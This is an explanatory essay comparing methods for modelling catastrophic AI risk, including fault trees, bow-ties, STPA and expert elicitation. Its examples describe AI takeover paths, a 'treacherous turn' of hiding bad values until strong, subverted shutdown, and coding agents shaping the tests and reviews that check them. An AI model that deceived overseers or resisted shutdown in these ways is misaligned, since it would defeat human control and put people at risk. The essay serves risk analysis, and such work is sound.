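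No arrow leads to the first, fifth or sixth condition. That is reasonable for the first, which is a fact about the world, but less obviously so for deterrence, where an analyst might want to add a decision. Barrett and Baum say their selection is illustrative and that others could extend it.

Human enhancement seems to be in the wrong place. It is meant to let people keep up with an AI so that the AI gains no decisive advantage over them. That would change what happens after a takeoff without limiting the takeoff itself, so an arrow to the other half of the containment branch would fit better.

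An intervention can also lower the risk in one branch while raising it in another. According to Baum and colleagues, strong confinement lowers the chance that containment fails but may make it harder to give the AI safe goals, because an AI cut off from people has less opportunity to learn what they value. If confinement lowered the probability of containment failure from 60 to 40 percent but raised the probability of goal failure from 40 to 65 percent, the probability of catastrophe, which is the product of the two, would rise from 24 to 26 percent.

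Bostrom favours strong confinement and has proposed an international project whose scientists would live in physical isolation. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked towards AGI, argues that an open project would be safer because contact with many people would help keep the AI's goals on course. Baum and colleagues mention that it may be possible to have both by giving a confined AI a large record of human decisions and ethical reflection. Whether that would teach it enough is an empirical question that they do not claim to have answered.

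### From the tree to a decision

A companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (Barrett and Baum, 2017), concentrates on the people and organisations developing ASI. Its smaller tree includes a route that ASI-PATH lacks, in which humans build an ASI directly, without a self-improving seed AI. An analyst who used only ASI-PATH would therefore record no risk from a project that reached superintelligence through human research alone.

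The chapter describes the risk as a race, in which people must develop safety measures before anyone builds an ASI. A fault tree does not show when events happen, so Barrett and Baum add event trees. One of them has a branch for each year from 2015 to 2100 in which an intellectual breakthrough might make ASI possible. They distinguish such an "insight" from "grind", the steady progress from applying known techniques, as when chips get cheaper. Forecasters can extrapolate grind from past trends much more easily than they can predict the date of an insight.

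Governments could regulate ASI research, but risky work might move to places without rules. Security agencies could covertly sabotage dangerous projects, which might slow them down but would also give developers a reason to hide their work. Funding safety research is cheaper than banning or giving up ASI, although the results might come too late. Barrett and Baum recommend comparing such options by how much each reduces the risk for a given cost. This avoids putting a price on human extinction, for which published values range from $600 trillion to infinity.

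They also recommend estimating how much a piece of research would improve a decision. The expected value of perfect information is how much better a result people can expect if they learn the truth before choosing than if they choose now. The research can't be worth more than this.

Suppose, for example, that a funder doesn't know which gate connects the failures of two safety measures, each with a 30 percent chance of failing. The funder can either make one measure infallible or halve the failure rate of both. If one working measure is enough, perfecting one lowers the risk to zero, while improving both leaves about 2 percent. If both measures are necessary, perfecting one leaves 30 percent and improving both leaves about 28 percent. A funder who considers the two cases equally likely expects a risk of 15 percent from either option. Learning the right gate first would let the funder choose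 the better option in each case, lowering the expected risk to about 13.9 percent. Perfect information about the gate is therefore worth about 1.1 percentage points of risk.

### What has aged

Barrett and Baum drew the tree before large language models existed in their present form. Whole brain emulation has its own main branch, divided into three steps. A language model that reached human-level general intelligence would fall under "other AGI", a catch-all with nothing below it. The self-improvement specialist fits current AI better, since its skill at programming and AI research resembles that of the coding agents developers now use. An analyst updating the tree would probably reduce emulation to a single event and divide both "other AGI" and the self-improvement specialist into several.

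The goal-safety branch also reflects its time in separating a flawed theory from a faulty implementation, a distinction that suits a system whose designers write its goals in code. Developers of language models instead train a system on examples and feedback, then have to find out what it has learned. Training can produce an unwanted goal even when the developers had a sensible aim and made no coding error, and it is unclear which of the five failure types that would be. Training with rewards has become ordinary practice, but nobody knows how to prove that a large language model's goals are safe.

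The scenario of a single AI taking off was more prominent when the tree appeared than it is now. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay on such scenarios, describes a version that was common "a decade or two ago", in which a small team with little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. ASI-PATH also allows for slower takeoffs, but it follows a single seed AI through one set of safeguards. Baum and colleagues left the effect of several ASIs to future research. If ten systems each carried an independent 5 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40 percent. Real systems would not be independent, since they might share a flaw or restrain one another. They might also cooperate against people, which the tree does not include as a separate event.

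More recently, Salib (2026) questioned whether takeoff would begin at all. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear the more capable system that resulted, much as people have reason to fear a more capable AI. ASI-PATH has no event for an AI that declines to improve itself, since its takeoff limits are measures that restrict an AI's ability to do so. Such an event would fit under Baum and colleagues' second condition, which requires that a seed AI is created and that it undergoes recursive self-improvement. Salib's argument is weaker if developers control the process and can have an obedient AI design its successor. Even if self-improvement is less likely, Salib says that regulators should redouble their attention to other AI risks.

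Barrett and Baum left every probability blank because they judged many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research, and they called their model version 1.0. Without probabilities, the tree is still useful as a qualitative model, but it cannot rank the 84,000 minimal cut sets, so it gives an emulated human brain the same weight as a self-improving program.

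## Other ways to lay out the pathways

In ASI-PATH, every catastrophe follows one sequence that begins with the takeoff of a seed AI. Some researchers think one sequence can't cover the many other routes to catastrophe. Others doubt that gates and yes-or-no events suit the problem. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which kind of model fits which AI risk. They advise considering the choice of model early, because a model's structure is hard to change later.

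### Sets of scenarios

The simplest alternative is a list of separate scenarios, any one of which would be enough for a catastrophe. Sotala (2019) took this approach in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* ("disjunctive" means joined by "or"). Several of his scenarios begin with the takeoff of one AI system through more hardware, faster hardware or better software, as in ASI-PATH. Others begin with a collective takeoff of many AI systems.

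AI systems could also gain power slowly as they make up more of the economy, which strengthens the incentive to hand them control. Sotala noted in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) that these routes can combine. For example, an AI that gained power gradually might then find a way to make itself far more powerful.

A list of routes can make the same danger look more likely than a list of conditions does, because each added route raises the total probability and each added condition lowers it. If six conditions each have an 80 percent chance, given the ones before, the probability that all of them hold is 26 percent. If four independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the probability that at least one does is 34 percent. Both descriptions can be right, since every route has conditions of its own. A set of scenarios is in effect an OR gate in a fault tree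 that doesn't yet show the conditions for each scenario.

Sotala also questioned whether an AI needs decisive strategic advantage to cause a catastrophe. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), he proposed a lower threshold called major strategic advantage, which is enough of an advantage to put human society at risk of catastrophe. An AI might act too early and kill hundreds of millions of people without ever being able to dominate the world. ASI-PATH would miss this case, because all its catastrophes require decisive strategic advantage. An AI might have reasons to act early, such as wanting only more freedom to act, or wanting to stop a more powerful AI from taking over first.

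Nobody knows what is missing from any such list. Jackson and colleagues report that no objective criteria exist for when a set of scenarios is large enough, so the resulting estimate may be only a lower bound. A lower bound can still help a funder compare two safeguards, but it is poor evidence that a risk is below some limit.

### Maps of the argument

People who disagree about AI risk often disagree about general claims, such as whether AI progress will be sudden. An argument map shows these claims and how they affect one another. For instance, if progress is sudden, people will probably get fewer warnings, which will give them fewer chances to correct their mistakes. Someone who rejects the claim that progress will be sudden can use the map to see which later claims to reconsider. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project published a map in 2022 of the main hypotheses and disagreements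 in the debate about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Carlsmith's chain of premises is a simpler map, a single line of claims in which each depends on the ones before it.

Other maps divide the future into scenarios that cannot overlap. A tree posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 first separates futures in which AI makes an existential catastrophe more likely from those in which it does not. It then divides the first group by whether the danger comes from many AI systems or a single dominant one. The single-AI branch splits again by whether the system understands what would cause such a catastrophe and, if so, whether it expects its own actions to cause one.

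To get the total probability of catastrophe, each scenario's probability is multiplied by the probability of catastrophe in that scenario, and the products are added. For example, if many AI systems share power with a probability of 60 percent and a single AI dominates with a probability of 40 percent, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent in the first case and 20 percent in the second, the total is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 14 percent. Addition is exact here because only one of the scenarios can happen. The tree's makers are mistaken in also calling the scenarios independent, because once one has happened, the probability of the other is zero.

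This layout also gives a more realistic view of some safeguards. Suppose a treaty made it impossible for a single AI to dominate. The 40 percent probability of that outcome would shift to other outcomes. If many AI systems shared power instead, with the same 10 percent risk as before, the total risk would fall from 14 to 10 percent. Deleting the single-AI branch without reassigning its probability would wrongly put the total at 6 percent.

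The drawback is that every possible future has to fit exactly one category. The 2026 tree counts an AI as dominant if it affects the probability of catastrophe more than all other AI systems combined. This rule is clear in principle but would be hard to apply to a race in which the leader keeps changing.

### A bow-tie for loss of control

A June 2026 paper, released before peer review, uses a bow-tie diagram to estimate the probability that humans lose control over advanced AI by 2070. The left side shows six threats, each with two or three barriers that might stop it. The right side shows six consequences: infrastructure collapse, economic breakdown, resource shortages, the permanent lock-in of non-human values, human marginalisation or extinction, and global cascades of failures. The right side also has barriers, such as emergency shutdown plans.

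Every threat has a probability of arising, and every barrier has a probability of failing when needed. The preprint gives deceptive alignment, in which an AI hides its real goals until it can act on them, a 20 percent chance of arising. The three barriers against it fail with probabilities of 60, 50 and 45 percent, so the path has a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45, or 2.7 percent. The same calculation for each threat gives:

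| Threat | Chance that it arises | Chance that all its barriers fail | Probability of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| AI that people can no longer correct | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Subverted shutdown | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| Malicious misuse | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |

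The preprint adds up the six paths, which gives about 12.4 percent before rounding. It then repeats the calculation 1,000 times with inputs drawn at random from a range around each value, and reports a median of 12.8 percent.

Adding the paths' probabilities is correct only if no two paths can happen together. If the paths are independent, the OR formula gives 11.8 percent, so the sum is slightly too high. The error grows if the paths tend to occur together. In the extreme case, where the other five occur only when the deception path does, the total is 2.7 percent. The preprint's assumption that the threats hardly overlap is difficult to defend, because an AI that seeks power has an obvious reason to deceive people and to resist being shut down.

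The error also grows as the inputs increase. If every barrier failed, the sum would be 89 percent, while the OR formula gives 62 percent. With the preprint's highest threat values, the sum would be 128 percent, which is impossible. The correct figure for independent threats would be 77 percent.

The preprint also assumes that the barriers on each path are independent, which has the opposite effect on the result. An AI capable of defeating one barrier may be capable of defeating the rest. If the two weaker barriers against deception failed whenever the strongest one did, the path's probability would be 9 percent instead of 2.7 percent. The published total could therefore be too low as easily as too high.

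The reported uncertainty is also too small. The preprint's 90 percent interval runs only from 11.3 to 14.4 percent, because the simulation draws every input separately and high draws tend to cancel out low ones. When the preprint sets all six threats to their lowest values, the result is about 8.2 percent, and at their highest values it is about 17.9 percent. This wider range is more believable, because an expert who is too optimistic about one threat may well be too optimistic about the others. Many inputs are guesses in any case. According to the preprint's notes, no source directly gives the numbers used for several barriers.

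A more serious mistake affects the right-hand side. The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale and concludes that barriers would keep the damage low to moderate even after people had lost control. But its formula multiplies every consequence by the probability of losing control, so the 1.85 is no evidence that a loss of control would be mild. Without that factor, the score is about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds the severities of six consequences that can happen together.

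The diagram is still useful for finding barriers that many paths rely on. Techniques for keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions appear on three of the six paths, and the preprint finds that making them stronger or weaker changes the total by about 10.5 percent of its value. It finds smaller effects for shutdown mechanisms, which appear on one path. Limits on computing power also appear on three paths, but the preprint does not test them. Using the preprint's inputs, making these limits stronger or weaker would change the total by about 11.6 percent. Such a ranking depends heavily on where the analyst has drawn each barrier.

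### Searching for missing branches

A bow-tie, like a fault tree, contains only the threats that the analyst has thought of. Describing risks by their general features can widen the search. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares six risks along seven dimensions, including whether humans or AI systems cause the harm, whether one system is involved or many, and whether the causes form a linear chain or feedback loops. Chin then draws a flowchart of one example of each risk, from a hazard through an event to the consequences.

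In this comparison, sudden and gradual loss of control have little in common. In the sudden case, a single highly competent AI carries out a plan that ends in human extinction. Most safeguards have to come early, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated AI research. The gradual case is a version of gradual disempowerment, and its hazard is that AI can do many tasks, a capability people mostly want. Safeguards therefore have to come later, in how society adopts AI and supports people who lose their jobs.

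Chin pairs each risk with a historical parallel. He compares sudden loss of control to the 1973 coup in Chile, and gradual loss to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms helped erase almost a trillion dollars of market value in under half an hour. The crash was sudden, but it followed a move to automated trading that had taken years. Such parallels make a pathway easier to imagine but don't show how likely it is.

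Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective, and some of the classifications are odd. For example, Chin classifies both kinds of loss of control as "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mainly on those directly involved, which hardly describes human extinction. Each flowchart covers only one scenario and gives no probabilities, and the scenario for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction.

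Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a more systematic search. Their assessors start from the properties of the AI system instead of from a list of familiar dangers. The properties, which they call aspects, fall into four categories:

- Capabilities: what the system can do, such as planning.
- Domain knowledge: what it knows about, such as biology or computer security.
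- Affordances: the tools, access and surroundings that let it act.
- Impact domains: the parts of society or nature that it could harm.

Each category divides into groups, then into single aspects, and finally into specific hazards.

For each aspect, the assessors imagine it at the highest plausible level while everything else stays the same. For planning, they might ask how good a system would have to be to deceive its operators strategically. They also consider two ways a system could cause harm, by succeeding at something people do not want or by failing at something they do want. The combination can be worse than either, as when a system is excellent at making plans but poor at foreseeing their side effects. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the largest harms to come from competence. Harms of this kind are also harder to test for, because a test has to specify in advance what would count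 as a harmful success.

The assessors then look at pairs of aspects. Internet access and knowledge of computer security, for example, may each be harmless in a system that lacks the other. The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, since twenty aspects form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. For larger groups, Wisakanto and colleagues rely instead on catalogues of known and imagined threats.

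Once the assessors have identified a hazard, they trace its path in both directions. They can use event trees to work forwards from the system's properties and fault trees to work backwards from a harm. The backward search may find paths that the forward search missed. At each step, they also consider how the risk might spread or grow. For example, small errors may accumulate, or many hospitals may adopt systems with the same flaw.

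Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of giving exact probabilities. The assessors record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice, and a software workbook combines the results into a report card. Bands are sensible when data are poor, but multiplying them widens the uncertainty. If three steps must all happen and each has a probability between 1 and 10 percent, the combined probability could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand.

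The method favours breadth over depth. Wisakanto and colleagues would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. They accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, but their search makes it less likely that a whole branch is missing.

### Modelling control and feedback

Engineers can estimate the reliability of a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a modern AI system does not divide into parts like this, and that it may fail in ways that nobody's diagram includes. Accidents can also happen when every part works as intended. Safety engineers have developed methods for such cases that focus on who controls what and whether those in control learn about problems in time.

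Carlucci and colleagues applied three of these methods to a hypothetical AI company that uses coding agents on its own software. They modelled a generic developer, using laws, research papers and companies' public documents. The company monitors and restricts its agents, logs their activity and has people review their code. Carlucci and colleagues therefore describe what could go wrong in a company of this type, and do not claim that any real developer has these problems.

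Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks whether a plan for controlling a system is complete. Carlucci and colleagues treated the published safety frameworks and laws as the plan, and looked for decisions that nobody was responsible for. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Four important tasks had no named person or team behind them:

- keeping the rules on access up to date
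- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter
- pausing or restricting an AI system
- reporting incidents

The documents also named someone who could expand the use of a model before an audit, but nobody who could reduce it.

Someone may hold a role that the company's public documents don't mention. But outsiders cannot check a safeguard if they don't know who operates it. This matters most for the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, which correspond to legal duties.

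Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the losses the company wants to avoid and the dangerous states that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. Next, the analyst considers how each instruction could be unsafe, for instance by coming too late, and what could cause that. In the diagram by Carlucci and colleagues, a safety team oversees the software engineers and AI agents that change the company's code.

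One of their examples is a stop order that arrives after the agent has done harm. The safety team may have recognised the problem but needed approval before acting, or the warning may have been waiting in a queue. Carlucci and colleagues question whether the 30-minute monitoring delay in the public record is short enough, given how fast agents work. If a monitor catches every harmful change but takes 30 minutes to report it, and a change takes effect after ten minutes, every warning arrives 20 minutes too late.

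The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) examines how normal variation in everyday work can add up to a dangerous result. Carlucci and colleagues divided the company's work into six activities and looked at what happens when several are at the edge of what is acceptable. One result is gradual drift, in which staff under pressure to work faster grant exceptions to the rules and remove alarms that have never caught a real problem. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressures weaken all the safeguards at once. A new model can also create a sudden gap in monitoring that was designed around the old one.

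In other patterns, the agent influences the people and tests that check it. As the agent writes more of the company's code, including tests and documentation, the company comes to judge the agent's later work by the agent's own habits. Human reviewers also tend to read the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, so they may check whether the code does what the agent described instead of judging for themselves whether it should be there.

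Carlucci and colleagues dropped two further patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was an ordinary software problem. They have not confirmed that the remaining four occur in practice. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but public documents mostly describe how they are supposed to work.

### The case against fault trees

Carlucci and colleagues considered fault trees, event trees and bow-ties before choosing their methods. They object mainly that all three trace an accident to the failure of individual parts, and so miss dangers that arise from the way working parts interact. For example, an analyst who asks only whether the monitor is broken will not find the late warning.

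This is a fair criticism of how people often use fault trees, but the events in a tree do not have to be broken parts. "The warning arrives too late" can be a basic event, and ASI-PATH already includes human decisions, such as creating an ASI without containment. An analyst is more likely to notice bad timing with STPA, though, because the procedure includes checking each instruction for it, while an analyst building a fault tree has to think of it unprompted.

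Feedback loops are a bigger problem because a fault tree cannot represent cycles. For example, when an agent writes the tests that later approve its own code, the effect of one round becomes a cause in the next. The analyst would have to draw each round separately or reduce the whole process to one event.

The objection that a gradual loss of control may lack a clear trigger applies mainly to event trees, which begin with one. A further objection is that there is too little data to estimate probabilities. Cyberattack analysts can break an attack into standard steps using a public catalogue of attackers' methods and decades of records. Loss of control has no such catalogue, and no catastrophic case has occurred. Carlucci and colleagues add that tests of what AI systems are inclined to do, rather than what they can do, are still too immature to supply reliable inputs. These are good reasons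 to distrust a precise probability at the top of the tree, but weaker reasons to stop using the tree as a qualitative model.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. Carlucci and colleagues give no probabilities and chose not to rank the dangers they found, because there is too little public information and a ranking would look more precise than it is. They leave the ranking to developers with access to internal records. Until someone does it, a company with limited staff cannot tell which problem to fix first, and a regulator cannot tell whether the overall risk is acceptable.

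The results also depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other people using the same documents would probably draw different diagrams and find different dangers, and they describe their findings as one defensible application of each method. They also warn that using a language model to suggest many of the scenarios could have skewed the selection. Fault trees vary between analysts too, but analysts can compare the trees' minimal cut sets, whereas it is harder to tell whether two control diagrams agree.

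FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an AI that deliberately works against its safeguards. Many researchers worry about that case most when they consider superintelligence.

### Choosing a method

Analysts can combine these methods. They could use STPA to find that an order to stop an AI might come too late, then add this event to the containment branch of a fault tree and study what else would have to go wrong. Carlucci and colleagues suggest applying their own methods in a similar order, starting with STECA to find missing responsibilities, then using STPA, then FRAM.

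The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop also expected the field to need several models, because different decisions require different information. A regulator who wants to know whether a system has crossed a risk limit needs a model that is clear near that limit. A developer choosing between safeguards needs one that represents the causes accurately. Two models may give different estimates of the total risk but rank the same safeguard first, which may be enough for the developer. That agreement is less reassuring if both models take their numbers from the same few experts.

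| Question | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which combinations of events would cause a defined outcome? | Fault tree | Represents feedback and gradual change poorly |
| Could a catastrophe come about in some other way? | Scenario set | Scenarios may overlap or be missing |
| Which claim do two people disagree about? | Argument map | Broad claims are hard to test |
| Which safeguards protect against each threat? | Bow-tie | Easy to overlook safeguards that fail together |
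| How do two kinds of risk differ, and where could people intervene? | Comparison by dimensions | Subjective categories, few examples |
| Which dangers has nobody considered yet? | Search through system aspects | Little detail on each danger |
| Is someone responsible for every safeguard? | STECA | Limited to what the documents describe |
| Could an instruction be wrong, missing or late? | STPA | No probabilities |
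| Could everyday work weaken the safeguards? | FRAM | Does not cover deliberate resistance by an AI |

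## Assigning probabilities by expert judgement

Barrett and Baum did not assign any probabilities in ASI-PATH. In 2017 they and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy assigned probabilities to its six main conditions, using a published dispute between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel. Bostrom had argued his side in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Goertzel had criticised it in two articles. Both men had studied the subject for years, so an outsider had no easy reason to ignore either.

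### A dispute turned into numbers

Baum and colleagues picked out three disagreements, each of which matches a condition in the tree.

Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about whether people would notice an AI's bad values in time. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which a moderately intelligent AI realises that people would reprogram it or shut it down if it showed its real values, so it behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel replies that sustained deception is difficult, and that an AI less intelligent than people would reveal its bad values before it learned to deceive them. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble". Containment is less likely to fail if people can spot bad values earlier.

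Bostrom and Goertzel also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI good values. Bostrom argues that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, is easier to build in than anything resembling human values, so even careful designers may fail. Goertzel, drawing on Sotala, accepts that human values are harder to learn than most concepts, but points out that AI systems are getting better at learning complicated things.

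Finally, they disagree about whether an AI with bad values might acquire better ones. Bostrom expects an AI to protect its goals, because a future self with different goals would not pursue the present ones. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds may converge on the same values, perhaps joy, growth and choice. He admits that such abstract values could allow much that people would find abhorrent.

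The probability of catastrophe is the product of the probabilities of the tree's six conditions. Baum and colleagues set three of these probabilities to 1 because the dispute does not concern those conditions, which are that superintelligence is possible, that people create a seed AI, and that nothing deters the ASI. For each of the other three, they estimated the probability that each man's position implies and then decided how much weight to give that position.

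| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| Humans fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.905 |

Baum and colleagues inferred these numbers from the two men's writings, although Goertzel commented on a draft. They kept the gap between the two containment numbers small because containment depends on the speed of takeoff and the restraints on a finished ASI, as well as on spotting bad values.

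The weights are their own judgements. They favoured Goertzel on deception because AI systems could already learn tasks such as recognising faces but were far from able to outwit people with lies. Because of that progress in learning, they also doubted that human values would be extremely hard to teach. They favoured Bostrom on whether an AI would improve its own values because they saw no reason for minds with different designs and experiences to all end up with the same values.

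Multiplying the weighted values gives 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905, or about 0.25. Equal weights give 0.26, Bostrom's positions alone give 0.51, and Goertzel's alone give 0.10. (Averaging those last two results, instead of averaging each factor, would give 0.31.)

The figures of 0.25 and 0.26 are close by coincidence, because the weights favour Goertzel on two points and Bostrom on the other. Swapping the two weights on one condition at a time raises the total to 0.29 for containment and 0.35 for human attempts to make the goals safe, and lowers it to 0.15 for the AI's own goals. The disagreement about the AI's own goals, which is the most speculative of the three, therefore has the largest effect. The treacherous turn has little effect, but only because Baum and colleagues assumed a gap of ten percentage points. Their reason for doubting it also described the AI systems of 2017, so an analyst using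 the model now should reconsider both the weight and the gap.

### How much the estimate can bear

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that they had no justification for setting three factors to 1. They thought that superintelligence was probably possible and deterrence unlikely, but that nobody could take the creation of a seed AI for granted. If the probability of creating one were 40 percent, the total probability would fall from 25 to 10 percent. They add that Bostrom and Goertzel could both be wrong, and that other plausible positions might move the total almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

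They made the estimates with little effort and warn that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. The lowest estimate in the table is 0.4 and no probability can exceed 1, so an error that large would mean that the true risk is much lower. The estimates also depend on circumstances, such as how hard people try to make the AI safe and how its designers build it.

Baum and colleagues observe that even Goertzel's 10 percent would justify extensive regulation, so the two men seem to agree that the risk is serious. But the 10 percent also assumes that someone creates a seed AI and that nothing deters the ASI, which weakens that conclusion.

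The estimates are more useful for explaining why Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about confinement, which may make containment failure less likely but goal failure more likely. On Bostrom's figures, attempts to give the AI safe goals already fail 90 percent of the time, so confinement can't make them much worse. Even if goal failure became certain, confinement would lower the total risk if it cut the chance of containment failure from 60 percent to below 54 percent. On Goertzel's figures, goal failure could rise from 40 percent to as much as 100 percent. If it reached 100 percent, confinement would lower the total risk only if it cut containment failure from 50 percent to below 20 percent. A developer would need to know how strongly confinement affects each probability, but Baum and colleagues did not estimate this.

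### Asking experts step by step

Baum and colleagues recommended formal surveys as a next step. Most procedures for expert elicitation descend from the Delphi method of the 1960s, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) summarises as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts, while a detailed risk model may rely on fewer than ten.

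The organisers start by defining the question. "Will containment fail?" leaves each expert to imagine a different event. A better version would be "If someone builds a superintelligent system before 2040, will people lose the ability to shut it down for at least a year before 2050?" For events under an AND gate, the organisers must also tell the experts to assume that the earlier events have happened, or the product of the probabilities will be wrong.

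The organisers then choose experts, looking for a range of opinions as well as knowledge. Knowing a subject does not make someone good at judging probabilities, so the organisers may add calibration exercises. A well-calibrated person's 70 percent forecasts come true about 70 percent of the time. Experts can learn whether they are too confident by answering practice questions with known answers, and some procedures give more weight to those who do well. For ASI, the practice questions have to come from more ordinary subjects, and skill at answering them may not carry over to questions about ASI.

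Each expert then makes estimates alone, so that the most senior or talkative person does not influence the rest. In IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a widely used version of Delphi, experts give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. An expert might answer 5 percent, 40 percent, 15 percent and "80 percent sure". Considering both extremes reduces overconfidence. Experts state their confidence because one person's "plausible range" may be much more cautious than another's.

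The experts then discuss their estimates and reasons, but they don't have to agree. They may find that two of them understood the question differently, or that one expert knows of evidence the others missed. Afterwards, everyone revises their numbers privately, which makes it easier to change their minds without giving in to the group.

Finally, the organisers combine the revised estimates, often by taking a simple average. An average can hide a split among the experts. If half of them say 1 percent and half say 39 percent, the average is 20 percent, which none of them believes.

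### From benchmark scores to probabilities

The research organisation SaferAI has used this procedure to connect AI test results to real-world harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general approach. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

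Each model estimates expected annual damage by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, each attacker's attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. With 100 groups making 10 attempts each, a 5 percent success rate and $200,000 of damage per success, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raised every factor by half, the expected damage would be about five times as high, so small effects on several factors can increase the damage more than a large effect on one.

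The team first used past incidents, published statistics and reviews by cybersecurity specialists to estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help. To check that one reviewer was paying attention, they secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, in a field with many past cases.

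Next, the team estimated how the factors would change as AI improves. They used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 based on real software flaws that companies paid people to find. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked about five from each benchmark. For each one, they asked experts to imagine an AI that could reliably solve that task and all the easier ones but usually failed at anything harder. The experts then estimated the value of the factor if attackers had full access to that AI.

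The model uses the experts' answers to convert a test score into a probability. Suppose that attackers without AI complete some step 20 percent of the time. Experts might raise this to 25 percent for attackers helped by an AI that can solve the second task, and to 40 percent if the AI can solve the fourth. If the AI's limit lies halfway between those tasks, the estimate would be about 33 percent. The experts estimate each step's probability assuming the previous step succeeded, so the model can multiply these probabilities to get the probability of a successful attack.

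Human experts made estimates for only one of the nine models, which covers a ransomware attack on a small business. Murray and colleagues invited 43 specialists, and nine took part. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, and give a range and a reason for each of the 50 estimates. They reviewed the estimates again after a workshop led by experienced forecasters. One such model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

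The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 1 while a quantity has no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable.

Murray and colleagues then checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group average, as they arguably should if everyone has the same information. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts and averaged 0.38, so some were only slightly less confident when they disagreed with the group. One expert's figure was a third of the starting value for attackers without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked that value. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability.

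For the other eight models, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts. They could compare its estimates with human ones only for the ransomware model. There, its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. These differences grew when the estimates were multiplied together, so the human experts' figures implied a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

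The simulated experts also made some mistakes that the people mostly avoided. They sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, even though it could by definition do everything the weaker one could. In two of the nine models, their estimates implied that attackers were less dangerous with the best AI of late 2025 than with no AI at all. They explained this partly by saying that AI tools can mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But they had replaced some wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetric ones, which lowered the average whether or not AI had any effect. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

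### Why loss of control is harder to estimate

Murray and colleagues believe their approach would also work for loss of control, since it too involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. So far they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks, and loss of control lacks several features that helped them there.

Criminals attacked computers long before AI could help them, so the experts had a starting value to adjust. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control to an AI has no equivalent without AI. An expert must therefore estimate the whole probability instead of how much to raise a known one. The team also chose mostly attacks that were already common. They say entirely new threats would need a different approach, and any catastrophic loss of control would be new.

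The factors also fit loss of control less well. A human attacker has already decided to do harm, so the main question is how much the AI helps. For loss of control, an analyst also has to estimate whether the AI would act against people's intentions, which a test of hacking ability does not measure. It is unclear what should replace the number of attackers. It could be the number of AI systems in use, the number of developers, or the number of occasions when a system could act unsupervised. These numbers could differ by a factor of millions, and the nine cyber experts disagreed most about this kind of quantity.

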